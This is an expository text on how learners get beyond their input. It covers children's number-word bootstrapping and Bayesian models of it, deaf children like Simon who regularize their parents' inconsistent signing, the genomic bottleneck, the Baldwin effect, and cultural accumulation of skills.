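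If the list goes back to "one", the second twin will use "one" for 1 thing, for 10 things and for 19. She has the same evidence as her sister and follows the same rule, but she has not learned the system of whole numbers. To rule out the loop, she would already have to know that numbers never start again. Rips and his colleagues conclude that bootstrapping presupposes the knowledge it is supposed to explain.

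A child could reject this loop because she already knows that "one" means exactly one and would not use it for ten fish. But a three-knower could not reject a list that goes from "nine" back to "four", since she has no fixed meaning for "four".

Some children seem to believe that the numbers loop. One child told an interviewer that the numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then "you go back to zero". Children may therefore first learn what each word in their list means and only later find out that the numbers never repeat. Carey could accept this, but then a child could not get the whole numbers from the induction about the next word alone.

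### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model to show that statistical learning could produce the leap. Each hypothesis is a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The model can combine the following operations in any way that makes a working program.

| Type | What the operations do |
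|---|---|
| Small sets | Check whether a set has exactly one, two or three members |
| Sets in general | Join two sets, find their overlap, remove one set from another, pick out one member |
| Logic | "And", "or", "not" and "if" |
| Count list | Find the next or previous word, check whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | Run the whole program again on another set |

The researchers left out any operation that turns the meaning of one number into the meaning of the next, or that makes numbers loop. The program that the model eventually settles on answers "one" if the set has one member. Otherwise, it takes one member away, runs itself on what is left, and answers with the word that comes after the result.

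Given three ducks, the program takes one away and runs again on the other two. It then takes away another and runs on the last duck, for which the answer is "one". For two ducks, it gives the next word in the counting list, "two", and for all three it gives the word after that, "three". The same program works for seven ducks, or for as many as the list has words for.

The model chooses between programs using Bayes' rule:

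probability of a program given the data ∝ prior probability × probability of the data if the program is right

The prior favors short programs and penalizes recursion. In the main simulation, the model assumed that a speaker has a 75 percent chance of using the correct word and otherwise picks one of the ten number words at random. The word the speaker used therefore has a probability of 0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775 under a program that returns that word, and 0.25/10 = 0.025 under a program that returns a different one. A program that has no answer for that set gives every word a probability of 1/10 = 0.1.

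These figures help explain why the model goes through the same levels as children. A program is penalized less for having no answer than for having a wrong one, so the first program to do well gets "one" right and has no answer for larger sets. "One" comes first because adults say it to children more than any other number word. Later, the three-knower program has no answer for a set of five, so each correct use of "five" in the model's input multiplies the odds of the counting program over the three-knower program by 0.775 ÷ 0.1 = 7.75.

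The penalty on recursion was a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the two programs were otherwise equally likely at the start, the counting program would become the more probable of the two at the thirteenth correct example, since 25 ÷ ln 7.75 ≈ 12.2. Such examples are rare in speech to young children, which is why the change comes late. The change is sudden because one program supplies the meanings of all the number words at once.

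The model went from one-knower to two-knower to three-knower and then to counting, although it considered thousands of other programs. But this sequence depended on the size of the penalty, which the researchers chose. Without the penalty, the model jumped to counting soon after learning "one", and with a much larger penalty it remained a four-knower for a long time. In *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023) varied the operations and the word frequencies, and found that only very restricted choices led the model through the levels seen in children to the whole numbers. The model shows that a learner could get to counting in this way, but it is weak evidence that children do.

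It also answers Rips and his colleagues only in part. When Piantadosi and his colleagues supplied examples in which six objects were again "one", the model learned that system, though they had to steer its search toward programs of the right kind. When the examples followed ordinary counting, the model did not settle on a loop, because loops need longer programs and predict the wrong words. In these loops the meanings start again while the list of words continues, whereas in the twins' case the list itself starts again. The model cannot produce that kind of loop because an ordinary list is built into its operation for finding the next word. Piantadosi and his colleagues suggest that a preference for simplicity would help here too, since a learner who has met fifty new words in a row should expect the next to be new. They did not test this, and children do know lists that loop, such as the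 days of the week.

### Why both sides claim the model

Piantadosi and his colleagues present the model as a defense of bootstrapping. None of its basic operations means "seven" or "the next number", but it learns a rule that covers both. Like Carey's account, the model also depends on the count list, because it could not build the counting program without an operation for finding the next word in the list.

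A follower of Fodor can claim the same model as an example of Fodor's view, because it could express every hypothesis it tests from the start, and learning changes only how probable each one is. Piantadosi and his colleagues accept much of this, writing that new concepts come from new combinations of old pieces and that the underlying system can stay the same throughout development. For this reason, Carey objects that the model does not bootstrap in her sense. Recursion makes the model's counting rule general, just as the lamp machine's built-in routine lets it check any number of lamps. The model therefore cannot show whether children gain expressive power unless we know whether they start out able to apply recursion to sets and words.

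The two accounts differ in a testable way. The model moves to counting because its input includes larger number words that its current program cannot explain, so a child who heard only "one", "two" and "three" would never make this change. On Carey's account, those three words could be enough to suggest the analogy. Das and his co-authors report that Gibson, Gunderson and Levine (2020) found that extra practice in counting up to three helped children reach the last level sooner. This favors Carey's account, although the practice might simply have made the children pay more attention to counting.

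Das and colleagues built a newer model around the analogy, described in a 2026 draft. A three-knower has to remember the count list and three separate meanings. She can save memory by storing only the list, the meaning of "one", and the rule that each next word adds one object. A two-knower has seen a step in the list match an added object only once, which could be a coincidence, but a three-knower has seen it twice. That would explain why children do not make the leap earlier. The rule then fails above four because the child cannot hold enough markers in mind, so she begins to define "five" as "one more than four". The number words become a new kind of symbol that she can use without picturing objects.

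The draft explains fractions in the same way. Children at first think of a fraction as an odd kind of whole number, so they calculate ½ + ⅓ as ⅖. They stop making such mistakes when they connect fractions with physical amounts that can be divided.

Das and colleagues say that their model overcomes Fodor's objection, because the learner gets access to new kinds of symbols only when something in her surroundings, such as the count list, suggests them. But the simulation of whole numbers selected from 75 systems of meanings, and the researchers had included the finished number system among them. The simulation shows how a child might come to prefer that system once it is available to her, but not how it could become available by learning, which was Fodor's question.

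## Children whose language is more systematic than their parents'

A few deaf children have developed a more orderly grammar than the adults around them. Researchers have studied one of these children, Simon, in particular detail. His parents, who are also deaf, learned American Sign Language (ASL) late.

### Simon and his parents

Simon's parents signed to each other and to him every day, but like most people who learn a language late, they never mastered parts of ASL grammar. They used the right form of a sign on one occasion and a wrong form on the next, and nothing in the context explained the difference. Simon had no better models at school. Bernath (2007), in *Examining Impoverished Input*, reports that the school did not use ASL and that none of Simon's classmates had deaf parents.

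Singleton and Newport tested Simon on verbs of motion, which convey a lot of information in one sign. To say that a car passed a tree, a signer moves one hand, in a shape that stands for vehicles, past the other hand, which stands for the tree. The handshapes, the movement and the location are separate morphemes, or smallest meaningful parts, so a signer can get one right and another wrong. Singleton and Newport compared Simon's signs with those of his parents and of eight children whose parents were native signers. The table gives some of the results, as reported by Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*.

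| | Parents | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and location, correct | About 65 to 75% | About 20 points higher |
| Handshape for the second object (the tree), correct | 43% and 37% | 59% |
| Handshape for a plane, correct | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| A handshape for vehicles that is wrong in ASL | 67% and 47% | 73% |

Simon did as well as the children of native signers on movement and location, but not on handshapes. His handshapes for the moving object were no more accurate overall than his parents'. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, point out that this part of ASL is so complex that even children of native signers learn it late. Simon might therefore have caught up after the age of seven. But *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks* describes deaf children with non-native models as getting close to their native peers without quite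 becoming native-like.

Simon's most striking advantage was on a task that required combining two changes to a sign. An ASL signer can change the movement of "give" in one way to show how many people receive something, and in another way to show how the giving unfolds over time. Simon's parents could make either change reasonably well. According to Bernath, his mother combined both correctly in one sign only 25 percent of the time and his father never did, while Simon always did. He may have learned two separate rules and put them together, much as the pupil with two librarians combined birthplaces and mayors.

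### By what standard he surpassed them

The vehicle handshape complicates the claim that Simon surpassed his parents. On average, his parents used the same wrong handshape in about 57 percent of their signs for vehicles, and Simon used it in 73 percent. He became more consistent than they were by moving further from ASL. This is also good evidence that he was not learning from a fluent signer, who would have shown him the right handshape.

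Judged against native signers' ASL, Simon surpassed his parents on most morphemes but not all. He did so because his parents' most common form was usually the right one. A child whose parents made the same mistake most of the time would probably learn to make it nearly always.

In the 1980s, the linguist Ulla-Britt Kotsinas studied immigrants in Stockholm. As Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) relate in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, the children learned Swedish mainly from adults who had learned it late. They spoke more consistently than those adults, but their Swedish still differed from that of native speakers.

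### Matching a frequency or making a rule

Suppose two children hear their parents add an ending to 60 percent of nouns, at random. One child also adds it to 60 percent of nouns, which researchers call frequency matching. The other regularizes the language by adding the ending to every noun. The table shows what each child would do with 100 nouns.

| | Child who matches | Child who makes a rule |
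|---|---|---|
| Nouns with the ending | 60 | 100 |
| Correct, if fluent speakers always use the ending | 60 | 100 |
| Correct, if fluent speakers never use it | 40 | 0 |
| Correct guesses about whether the parents will use it | 52 | 60 |

The figure of 52 assumes that the first child guesses at random, choosing "ending" 60 percent of the time, and so is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always guessing the more common form works better, even though it misrepresents how the parents talk. The chess model in *Transcendence* gained in a similar way by almost always picking its most probable move.

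In 2005, Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults a language of 51 invented words by showing them videotaped scenes with spoken sentences. A determiner, a small word like "the", followed nouns 45, 60, 75 or 100 percent of the time, depending on the group. When the adults then described new scenes, they used the determiner on average about as often as they had heard it. Three-quarters of the 60 percent group used it without any pattern.

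The researchers then taught a smaller language to children of about six. Of the seven children who heard the determiner 60 percent of the time in sentences, five followed a rule. One always used the determiner, and four always left it out.

Leaving out the determiner made the less common option the rule, the opposite of what Simon did, only if we ignore the lessons in which the researchers taught nouns on their own. If we count those lessons, the children had heard the determiner with only 35 percent of nouns, so most of them had followed the more common pattern. They may also have left it out because shorter sentences are easier to say. When they judged other people's sentences, they preferred those that included it.

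The experiment was too small to show a difference between ages by itself. The 60 percent group included only four adults, and two of them also left out the determiner. The difference became statistically significant when Hudson Kam and Newport compared the children with the adults from their first experiment, but those adults had learned a larger language in a different way.

### When adults regularize too

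In 2009 Hudson Kam and Newport showed that adults also regularize if the input is inconsistent enough. Every adult heard the main determiner with 60 percent of nouns. For one group, the remaining nouns had no determiner. For the other groups, the remaining nouns were split at random among 2, 4, 8 or 16 other determiners. Adults who heard 2 others used the main determiner slightly more often than they had heard it. Those who heard 16, each with only 2.5 percent of nouns, used the main determiner almost 90 percent of the time.

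Adults fell back on the main form because the rival words were unpredictable. Rarity alone does not explain this, since adults learned all sixteen determiners when the researchers kept them just as rare but tied each one to a particular noun. In a further experiment, children almost always regularized, whereas adults did so only when the inconsistency was most complex.

This helps explain Simon's case because his parents' errors were also scattered. They often replaced the correct form with any of several wrong ones, so the correct form could still be more common than any single wrong one even when they used it less than half the time.

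### Whether regularizing requires innate grammar

Some linguists attribute such results to an innate capacity for language. Derek Bickerton proposed that children who hear a language lacking some of the usual grammar use innate knowledge of how languages work to fill the gaps. Bernath proposes, more narrowly, that only children can build formal grammatical features such as agreement, in which a verb changes to match its subject or object, and that they do so whenever their input gives them enough to work with. He concedes that this does not explain why languages sometimes lose agreement over the centuries.

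People also regularize outside language. In experiments that began in the 1950s, psychologists asked people to guess which of several lights would flash next. When one of two lights flashed 70 percent of the time, adults usually guessed it about 70 percent of the time. When there were three lights, some adults chose the most common one more often than it flashed, and young children were more likely than adults to do so. These results resemble those for determiners, although the task involves no grammar. The psychologist Elissa Newport has suggested that children regularize because they are worse at learning inconsistent material. That would also explain why adults start to regularize as children do when they have to keep track of sixteen competing determiners.

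Mandelshtam and Komarova show mathematically that a very simple learner can surpass her source without any knowledge of language. We can picture her on a ladder with *L* steps. At the bottom she never uses a form, at the top she always uses it, and halfway up she uses it half the time. She climbs one step whenever she hears the form, unless she is at the top, and goes down one whenever she hears its rival, unless she is at the bottom.

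If her parents use the form 60 percent of the time, she climbs six times for every four times she goes down. She therefore drifts upward and spends most of her time near the top. In the long run, the average share of the time she uses the form is

1 + (1/*L*) × [(*L* + 1)/(λ^(*L*+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

where λ is the frequency of the form divided by the frequency of its rival, here 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

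| Steps on the ladder | How often the learner uses a form she hears 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 98% |

If the ladder has only one step, the child repeats whichever form she heard last, so on average she uses the majority form as often as her parents do. With any longer ladder, she uses it more often than they do.

A longer ladder also takes longer to climb, especially if the parents are inconsistent. A learner who starts halfway up a 100-step ladder needs 50 examples to reach the top if her parents are perfectly consistent. If they use the form 60 percent of the time, she gains only about 20 steps per 100 examples and needs roughly 250. This slower learning fits Singleton and Newport's suggestion that Simon's handshapes at seven were like those of a younger child of native signers.

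When there are more than two forms, the model favors the most common one, even if the source uses it less than half the time. It can therefore explain how Simon got the handshape for a plane right 67 percent of the time when his parents averaged 28 percent, provided that each of their wrong handshapes was less common than the right one. Mandelshtam and Komarova acknowledge that the model fits his scores as a whole only roughly.

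They describe their learner as having no explicit innate biases, but this is true only of biases about language. The ladder is an inductive bias, because a learner who kept a running count of both forms would stay at 60 percent. The model also starts with a list of competing forms, whereas Simon had to discover that a sign has a handshape and a movement that vary separately, and which handshapes were alternatives to one another. The model gives good reason to think that choosing among competing forms takes no innate grammar. It does not address how a learner discovers the parts of a sign, which is closer to the problem in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

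### Homesign and a new language in Nicaragua

Some deaf children are exposed to even less language than Simon was. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and if nobody around them signs, they often invent gesture systems, called homesign, to communicate with their families. Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander studied homesigning children in the United States and Taiwan in the 1990s, and found that the children combined their gestures more consistently than their mothers did. The children's systems also resembled one another more than they resembled their own mothers' gestures. The children could not have produced these patterns just by using their mothers' most common forms more often, because the mothers' gestures did not contain these patterns. Homesign is therefore better evidence than Simon's signing that children contribute some structure of their own, though a preference for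 certain ways of ordering information need not be specific to language.

A full language developed among homesigners in Nicaragua after a school for deaf children in Managua brought together many deaf people who had previously had little contact with one another. Teachers there did not promote signing, but the children signed among themselves, and each new group learned from those who had come before.

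The psychologist Ann Senghas compared people who had entered the school before 1984 with those who had entered later. Signers can rotate a verb in space to show who is involved in an action. According to Bernath, the earlier group accepted both rotated and unrotated verbs in most situations, and used both themselves. The later group had been signing for less time, but they had turned the rotation into a rule and almost always required it.

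The older signers did not adopt the new rule, which suggests that people have to be young to make such a change. But no one recorded exactly what each child saw and when, so we cannot compare a child with the people she learned from, as we can in Simon's case. Not every part of the language changed quickly. *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language* reports modest differences between the second and third groups of signers in how they represent motion.

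Linguists have a similar debate about creoles, languages that emerge when people with no common language have to communicate. Bickerton argued that children played the main role in forming them, while many later scholars argued that adults did. Adone, in *The Acquisition of Creole Languages*, concludes that both must have contributed. Adults might supply most of the forms and children might make their use regular, which would fit Hudson Kam and Newport's experiments.

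### Chains of learners in the laboratory

Even if each adult learner appears to reproduce the inconsistency in what she hears, a chain of such learners may remove it over several generations. Suppose each learner uses the less common of two forms nine-tenths as often as she heard it. If the first learner hears it 40 percent of the time, she will use it 36 percent of the time, and researchers running a small experiment could easily mistake this for matching. If each learner teaches the next, the tenth will use it only about 14 percent of the time, since 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.14.

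Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott (2010) taught adults a small language with two plural markers that varied unpredictably. A single adult learning from this input mostly reproduced the variation. When each adult's output became the next adult's lesson, the choice of marker came to depend on the noun over successive learners. Both markers often survived, but a learner could predict which one to use.

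Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) had already used such chains to study how structure arises. They began with random words for 27 pictures of colored shapes in motion. Each adult studied the words for about half of the pictures and then named all of them, and the next adult learned from those answers. After ten learners the languages were much easier to learn, but mainly because they had lost most of their words. One chain ended with a single word for everything that moved horizontally.

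The researchers then ran new chains, removing duplicates from each lesson so that no learner saw the same word for two pictures. This time the words developed parts. In one chain, the beginning of a word came to indicate color and the end motion. A learner could therefore name a picture correctly without having studied its word, which nobody could have done with the original random list. The participants were only trying to repeat what they had learned, and none of them designed the system.

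These chains show that adults alone can develop a systematic language, so the changes in Nicaragua need not all have come from a special ability of children. But the participants already spoke a language whose words have meaningful parts, and they may have expected the new language to work the same way. The experiments are better evidence about how small changes accumulate than about how language began.

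### What children need early

Simon's parents signed with inconsistent grammar, but they signed to him from birth. Many deaf children have little access to any language in their first years, and better exposure later does not fully make up for it.

Berk's *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language* followed two such children, who first encountered ASL at about six and then had signers around them all the time. Bernath reports that they rarely made mistakes with verbs that point to a place. With verbs that have to agree with a person, they were right about 20 percent of the time and did not improve over the months of the study. They had better models than Simon did but learned much less of this part of the grammar.

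Other studies of people who learn a first language late give similar results. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* reviews experiments with people who first learned ASL at nine or older. The participants had trouble understanding even simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, and relied on what was likely to happen in the world rather than on the order of the signs. The tests also placed demands on working memory, so they may have underestimated the participants' ability. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* found that people exposed to ASL from birth did best in it, followed by those first exposed before age 6, at school before 12, and at school after 12.

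Imperfect input is less of an obstacle if children get it early. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* cites a study of deaf children whose hearing parents were learning ASL themselves. Children who had seen signing by six months knew as many signs as the comparison group. Vocabulary is easier to pick up than the grammar that gave Simon's parents trouble, so the result doesn't show that these children would match native signers in everything. But it suggests that hearing parents don't need to sign well before they start signing to a deaf baby.

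## What evolution and culture supply to a learner

Innate learning mechanisms, shaped by natural selection over many generations, probably made Simon's signing consistent. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes evolution as a slow form of learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. On this view, a species acquires its innate capacities through its ancestors' successes and failures, and each new member inherits them without having to learn them.

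### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. Zador puts the brain at about 100 billion neurons, with at least 1,000 connections, or synapses, for each. A plan that said where one connection leads would have to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A list of all the connections would need

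10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

A small animal's genome has enough room to specify how its neurons connect. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, and closely related worms have nearly identical wiring.

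The human genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. This does not mean that people learn most of what they can do, because a short rule can specify many connections. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" can wire a grid of any size. Rules can also produce specific behavior. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

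Experience does not have to supply the missing information either, because much of the wiring may be random detail that makes little difference. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a generative model, which produces new examples of a type from a compressed description and some randomness. The calculation limits the length of the description of the endowment, but we can infer very little from it about how much a brain grown from that description can do.

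### Growing a network from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short description could carry a particular skill. Their main network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and could learn to recognize handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. A second network, with only 1,973 numbers, represented the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it returned the strength of the connection between them.

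The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, and then used the small one to grow a new large network. After 500 rounds, a newly grown network recognized 94 percent of digits before any training, compared with about 10 percent for a network with random connections.

The grown networks had a head start but did not learn faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the experiment with color photographs, the grown network started well ahead and then improved along the same curve as a random one. The genome for digits even slowed a network slightly when it was learning to recognize clothing. The genome for photographs was more widely useful. When the researchers used it to grow only the first two of a network's nine layers, the network learned to read house numbers faster than one with random connections.

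Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained every network in each generation and chose the parents by how well they did after training, but the offspring inherited the connections their parents had *before* training, with small random changes. After 4,000 generations on a task that involved matching items to their attributes, the networks were no better before training than networks that had not evolved. However, they needed only 148 rounds of training to reach a set standard, compared with 1,597 for the unevolved networks.

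Selection can therefore supply either an ability or a readiness to acquire one, and a test at birth would reveal only the ability. Both simulations are highly simplified. Shuvaev and colleagues let what the large network had learned flow back into its genome, which they admit is biologically unrealistic. Midler and Pan Vazquez let offspring inherit every connection, so their simulation had no bottleneck. They also measured learning speed on the same task they had used for selection, so their networks may have evolved a readiness to learn that task without gaining any greater general capacity to learn.

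### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 the psychologists James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each proposed a way that learning could affect what an animal's descendants inherit, even though it does not change the genes the animal passes on. This is now called the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful behavior survive and breed. Among their descendants, those born with part of the behavior have less to learn, so they do better still. Over many generations, animals can come to inherit behavior that their ancestors had to learn.

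*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a simulation to show how strongly learning could affect evolution. Each organism had a brain with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings was useful. Having 19 of the 20 connections right was no better than having none right, so selection could not favor organisms that were closer to the useful setting.

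One gene controlled each connection. It could fix the connection correctly (1), fix it incorrectly (0) or leave a switch for the organism to set during its life (?). Organisms learned by trying random switch settings until the brain worked. Each generation had 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 tries, and at the start half the genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0 (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*).

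An organism with even one 0 could never succeed. For the others, the chance of success depended on how many switches they had.

| Genes already correct | Switches left to set | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |

Without learning, all these organisms would fail. With learning, each additional correct gene improves an organism's chances, so selection can favor it. Organisms that succeeded sooner also had more offspring, in proportion to

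1 + 19 × (tries left ÷ 1,000)

An organism that succeeded on its 500th try therefore had 10.5 times as many offspring, on average, as one that never did. By about the twentieth generation, the 0s had vanished and roughly 55 percent of the genes were 1s, even though no organism had passed on what it learned.

The other 45 percent of genes remained switches. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a few remaining switches take so little time to set that selection hardly favors replacing them. That could explain the last four or five, but 45 percent of 20 genes is nine, and nine switches have 512 possible settings. Inman Harvey (1993) attributed the rest to chance. If every organism happens to inherit a switch (?) at the same place, there is no 1 there for selection to favor, and the simulation had no mutations to supply one.

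Hinton and Nowlan note that their organisms had to recognize when they had found the right setting. The organisms in the simulation have this ability from the start, and the Baldwin effect does not explain where it came from. The boy in the *Meno* needed a similar ability to reject his wrong answers.

### Whether selection needed the help

Evolution can sometimes solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan reported that it never did, and argued that even if a perfect organism arose by luck, mating would break up its combination of genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that this argument was mistaken. A perfect organism that mates with a random partner has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing a perfect offspring, and it mates about 20 times as often as the others. It therefore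 leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, so the number of perfect organisms grows. The right combination took over the population in 14 of 100 runs without learning.

They also found that the original parameters were finely tuned. An organism with half of its 20 genes undecided has 1,024 combinations to search and gets 1,000 tries. With 30 genes and the same number of tries, the learning population would need more than 1,000 generations.

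The learners had also made far more attempts. A thousand organisms with a thousand tries each can test a million settings per generation. Santos and colleagues found that a population of 100,000 without learning solved the problem in about 28 generations, so adding one organism helped about as much as adding ten tries. Learning is still more efficient if a try takes less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce another organism, which seems likely for most animals. That was part of Hinton and Nowlan's argument too.

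More recent work supports the Baldwin effect as a search method. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) proves that on one artificial problem of adjustable difficulty, the time a Baldwinian search takes does not depend on the difficulty, whereas ordinary evolutionary search slows down steeply as difficulty increases. This does not show that the effect matters in nature, and Santos and colleagues knew of no clear case in which biologists had shown both that animals first learned a trait and that the trait later became innate.

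### Culture and the ratchet effect

People can also pass on what they learn without genetic change. Kirby (2017) writes in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that human knowledge is not limited to what one person could acquire in a lifetime. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues named the process behind this the ratchet effect. Someone improves a tool, others copy it accurately enough to keep the improvement, and a later user improves it again. Accurate copying works like the catch on a ratchet, which stops the wheel from slipping back.

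A community can know much more than any of its members. No one person could mine the ore, refine the fuel, make the glass and write the software for a modern car. Each learner takes in a small part of what the community knows and may add a little to it, so a culture can advance a long way although nobody in it gets far ahead of their teachers.

Dean and colleagues (2012) compared how well children and other primates build on what they have learned, using a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours. Three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. Children did better if others had shown them what to do or shared rewards with them, and if they copied others.

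### Why the number of learners matters

Copying usually loses something, so culture needs a way to make up the losses. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled a population in which everyone tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than this expert, and a few end up better by luck or by experiment. The next generation then copies whoever is best. The average skill changes in each generation by

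β × (ln *N* + 0.577) − α

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far the most typical learner falls short of the expert, and β is how much learners vary. Skills that are hard to copy have a large α. The table shows the change for two skills, with β set to 1.

| Learners | Easy skill (α = 3) | Hard skill (α = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| 100 | +2.2 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | +4.5 | +0.5 |

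The average learner falls short of the expert at both skills. About one learner in 20 surpasses the expert at the easy skill, but only about one in 1,100 does at the hard one. Skills advance because the next generation learns from these exceptional learners. A dozen people are therefore enough to maintain the easy skill, while the hard one needs about 616.

Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over roughly 8,000 years, he argues, Tasmanians lost valuable skills and technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing and fishing spears. On his account, they learned as well as anyone else, but too few of them were in contact with one another to replace the skills lost in copying.

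Many archaeologists doubt this explanation. Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them, and comparisons of hunter-gatherers have often found that environmental risk predicts the complexity of their tools better than population size does. The model also assumes that everyone can identify and learn from the best person. If children learn mainly from their parents, a larger population helps much less.

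Other evidence fits the model better. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. But better tools can also feed more people, so the correlation does not show which came first. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can set the group size. In a computer game that Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. Larger groups, of up to 16 players, were better at keeping the net from deteriorating. These studies make it plausible that the number of learners matters for hard skills, but the Tasmanian case remains unproven.

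### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In Henrich's model, learners do not need to know why the expert's method works. Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi (2019) tested whether real people could improve a device without knowing why it works. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each one. Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five tries to make the wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each could see the previous participant's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had gone with them.

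Two principles govern the wheel's speed. It accelerates faster when the weights are near the hub, because the wheel is then easier to turn. An uneven arrangement can also help, since a weight in the right position gives the wheel a push at the start. After their attempts, participants looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster.

The wheels became faster along the chains, but the later participants predicted no better than the first. In a second version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This improved neither the wheels nor overall understanding. Many theories mentioned only one of the two principles. People who inherited such a theory understood that principle better and the other one worse, apparently because they experimented less.

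Osiurak and colleagues (2021) dispute the conclusion that understanding matters little. In a partial replication, they found that people's understanding of the wheel improved as the wheel got faster. They argue that people learn from a device by reasoning about how it works, and that others' designs give them something to reason about.

The two experiments gave different results on whether understanding grows, so neither establishes how often it does. The original result still shows that performance can improve faster than understanding when success is easy to measure. A wheel with four movable weights is a favorable case because a participant can try an arrangement, read the speed and keep the faster arrangement. Someone building a boat has many more choices and may wait months to find out which was wrong.

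### What makes humans different

Other animals learn from one another, but only humans have built up anything like physics or a legal system. One explanation is that humans evolved more general intelligence, which makes them better at every kind of problem. Tomasello and others think the main difference is a set of inborn skills for learning from other people. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture supplies many of those skills as well.

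| Explanation | What genes supply | What other people supply |
|---|---|---|
| More general intelligence | Better learning and reasoning about everything | Knowledge and techniques |
| Inborn social learning | Specialized skills for imitating, communicating and understanding others | Most of what a person comes to know |
| Culturally learned thinking skills | A sociable temperament, attention to faces and voices, stronger general learning | Knowledge, and also the ability to imitate and to understand minds |

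Herrmann and colleagues (2007) designed a set of tests to separate the first two. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount of food. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of these right, and the orangutans 59 percent. Other tasks were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The children got about 74 percent of these right, while both kinds of ape got between 33 and 36 percent.

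If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. General intelligence may develop later, since human adults easily outdo apes at physical problems. But by adulthood people have also spent years learning physics from others, directly or indirectly.

De Waal and colleagues (2008) objected that the social tasks favored the children, who were dealing with their own species while the apes had to read human behavior. This could explain part of the gap, but not the equal scores on physical tasks, which are the stronger evidence against a large innate advantage in general intelligence at that age.

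The children had already spent two and a half years with people who pointed, talked and played copying games, so the comparison does not show that their social skills were innate. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that imitation, the understanding of other minds, and language come from culture, as reading does. Reading is too recent for humans to have evolved genes for it, yet literate adults have a region of the brain that responds especially to written words, so a specialized thinking skill can come from culture.

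To imitate someone sticking out a tongue, a baby has to know which of her own movements matches, even though she has never seen her own tongue. Heyes suggests that babies learn the links between seeing a movement and making it from mirrors, from adults who copy them, and from moving in time with other people. If so, newborns should not be able to imitate. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants at four ages between one and nine weeks and found no sign that they could, although researchers who had reported newborn imitation dispute the study's methods.

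Adults can also learn to link the sight of one movement to making a different one. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) had people practice moving their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and their index finger when they saw a little finger move. Afterwards, watching an index finger move prepared the muscles of the little finger. Experience can therefore change these links, but this doesn't show that they were learned originally, because practice might also change innate links.

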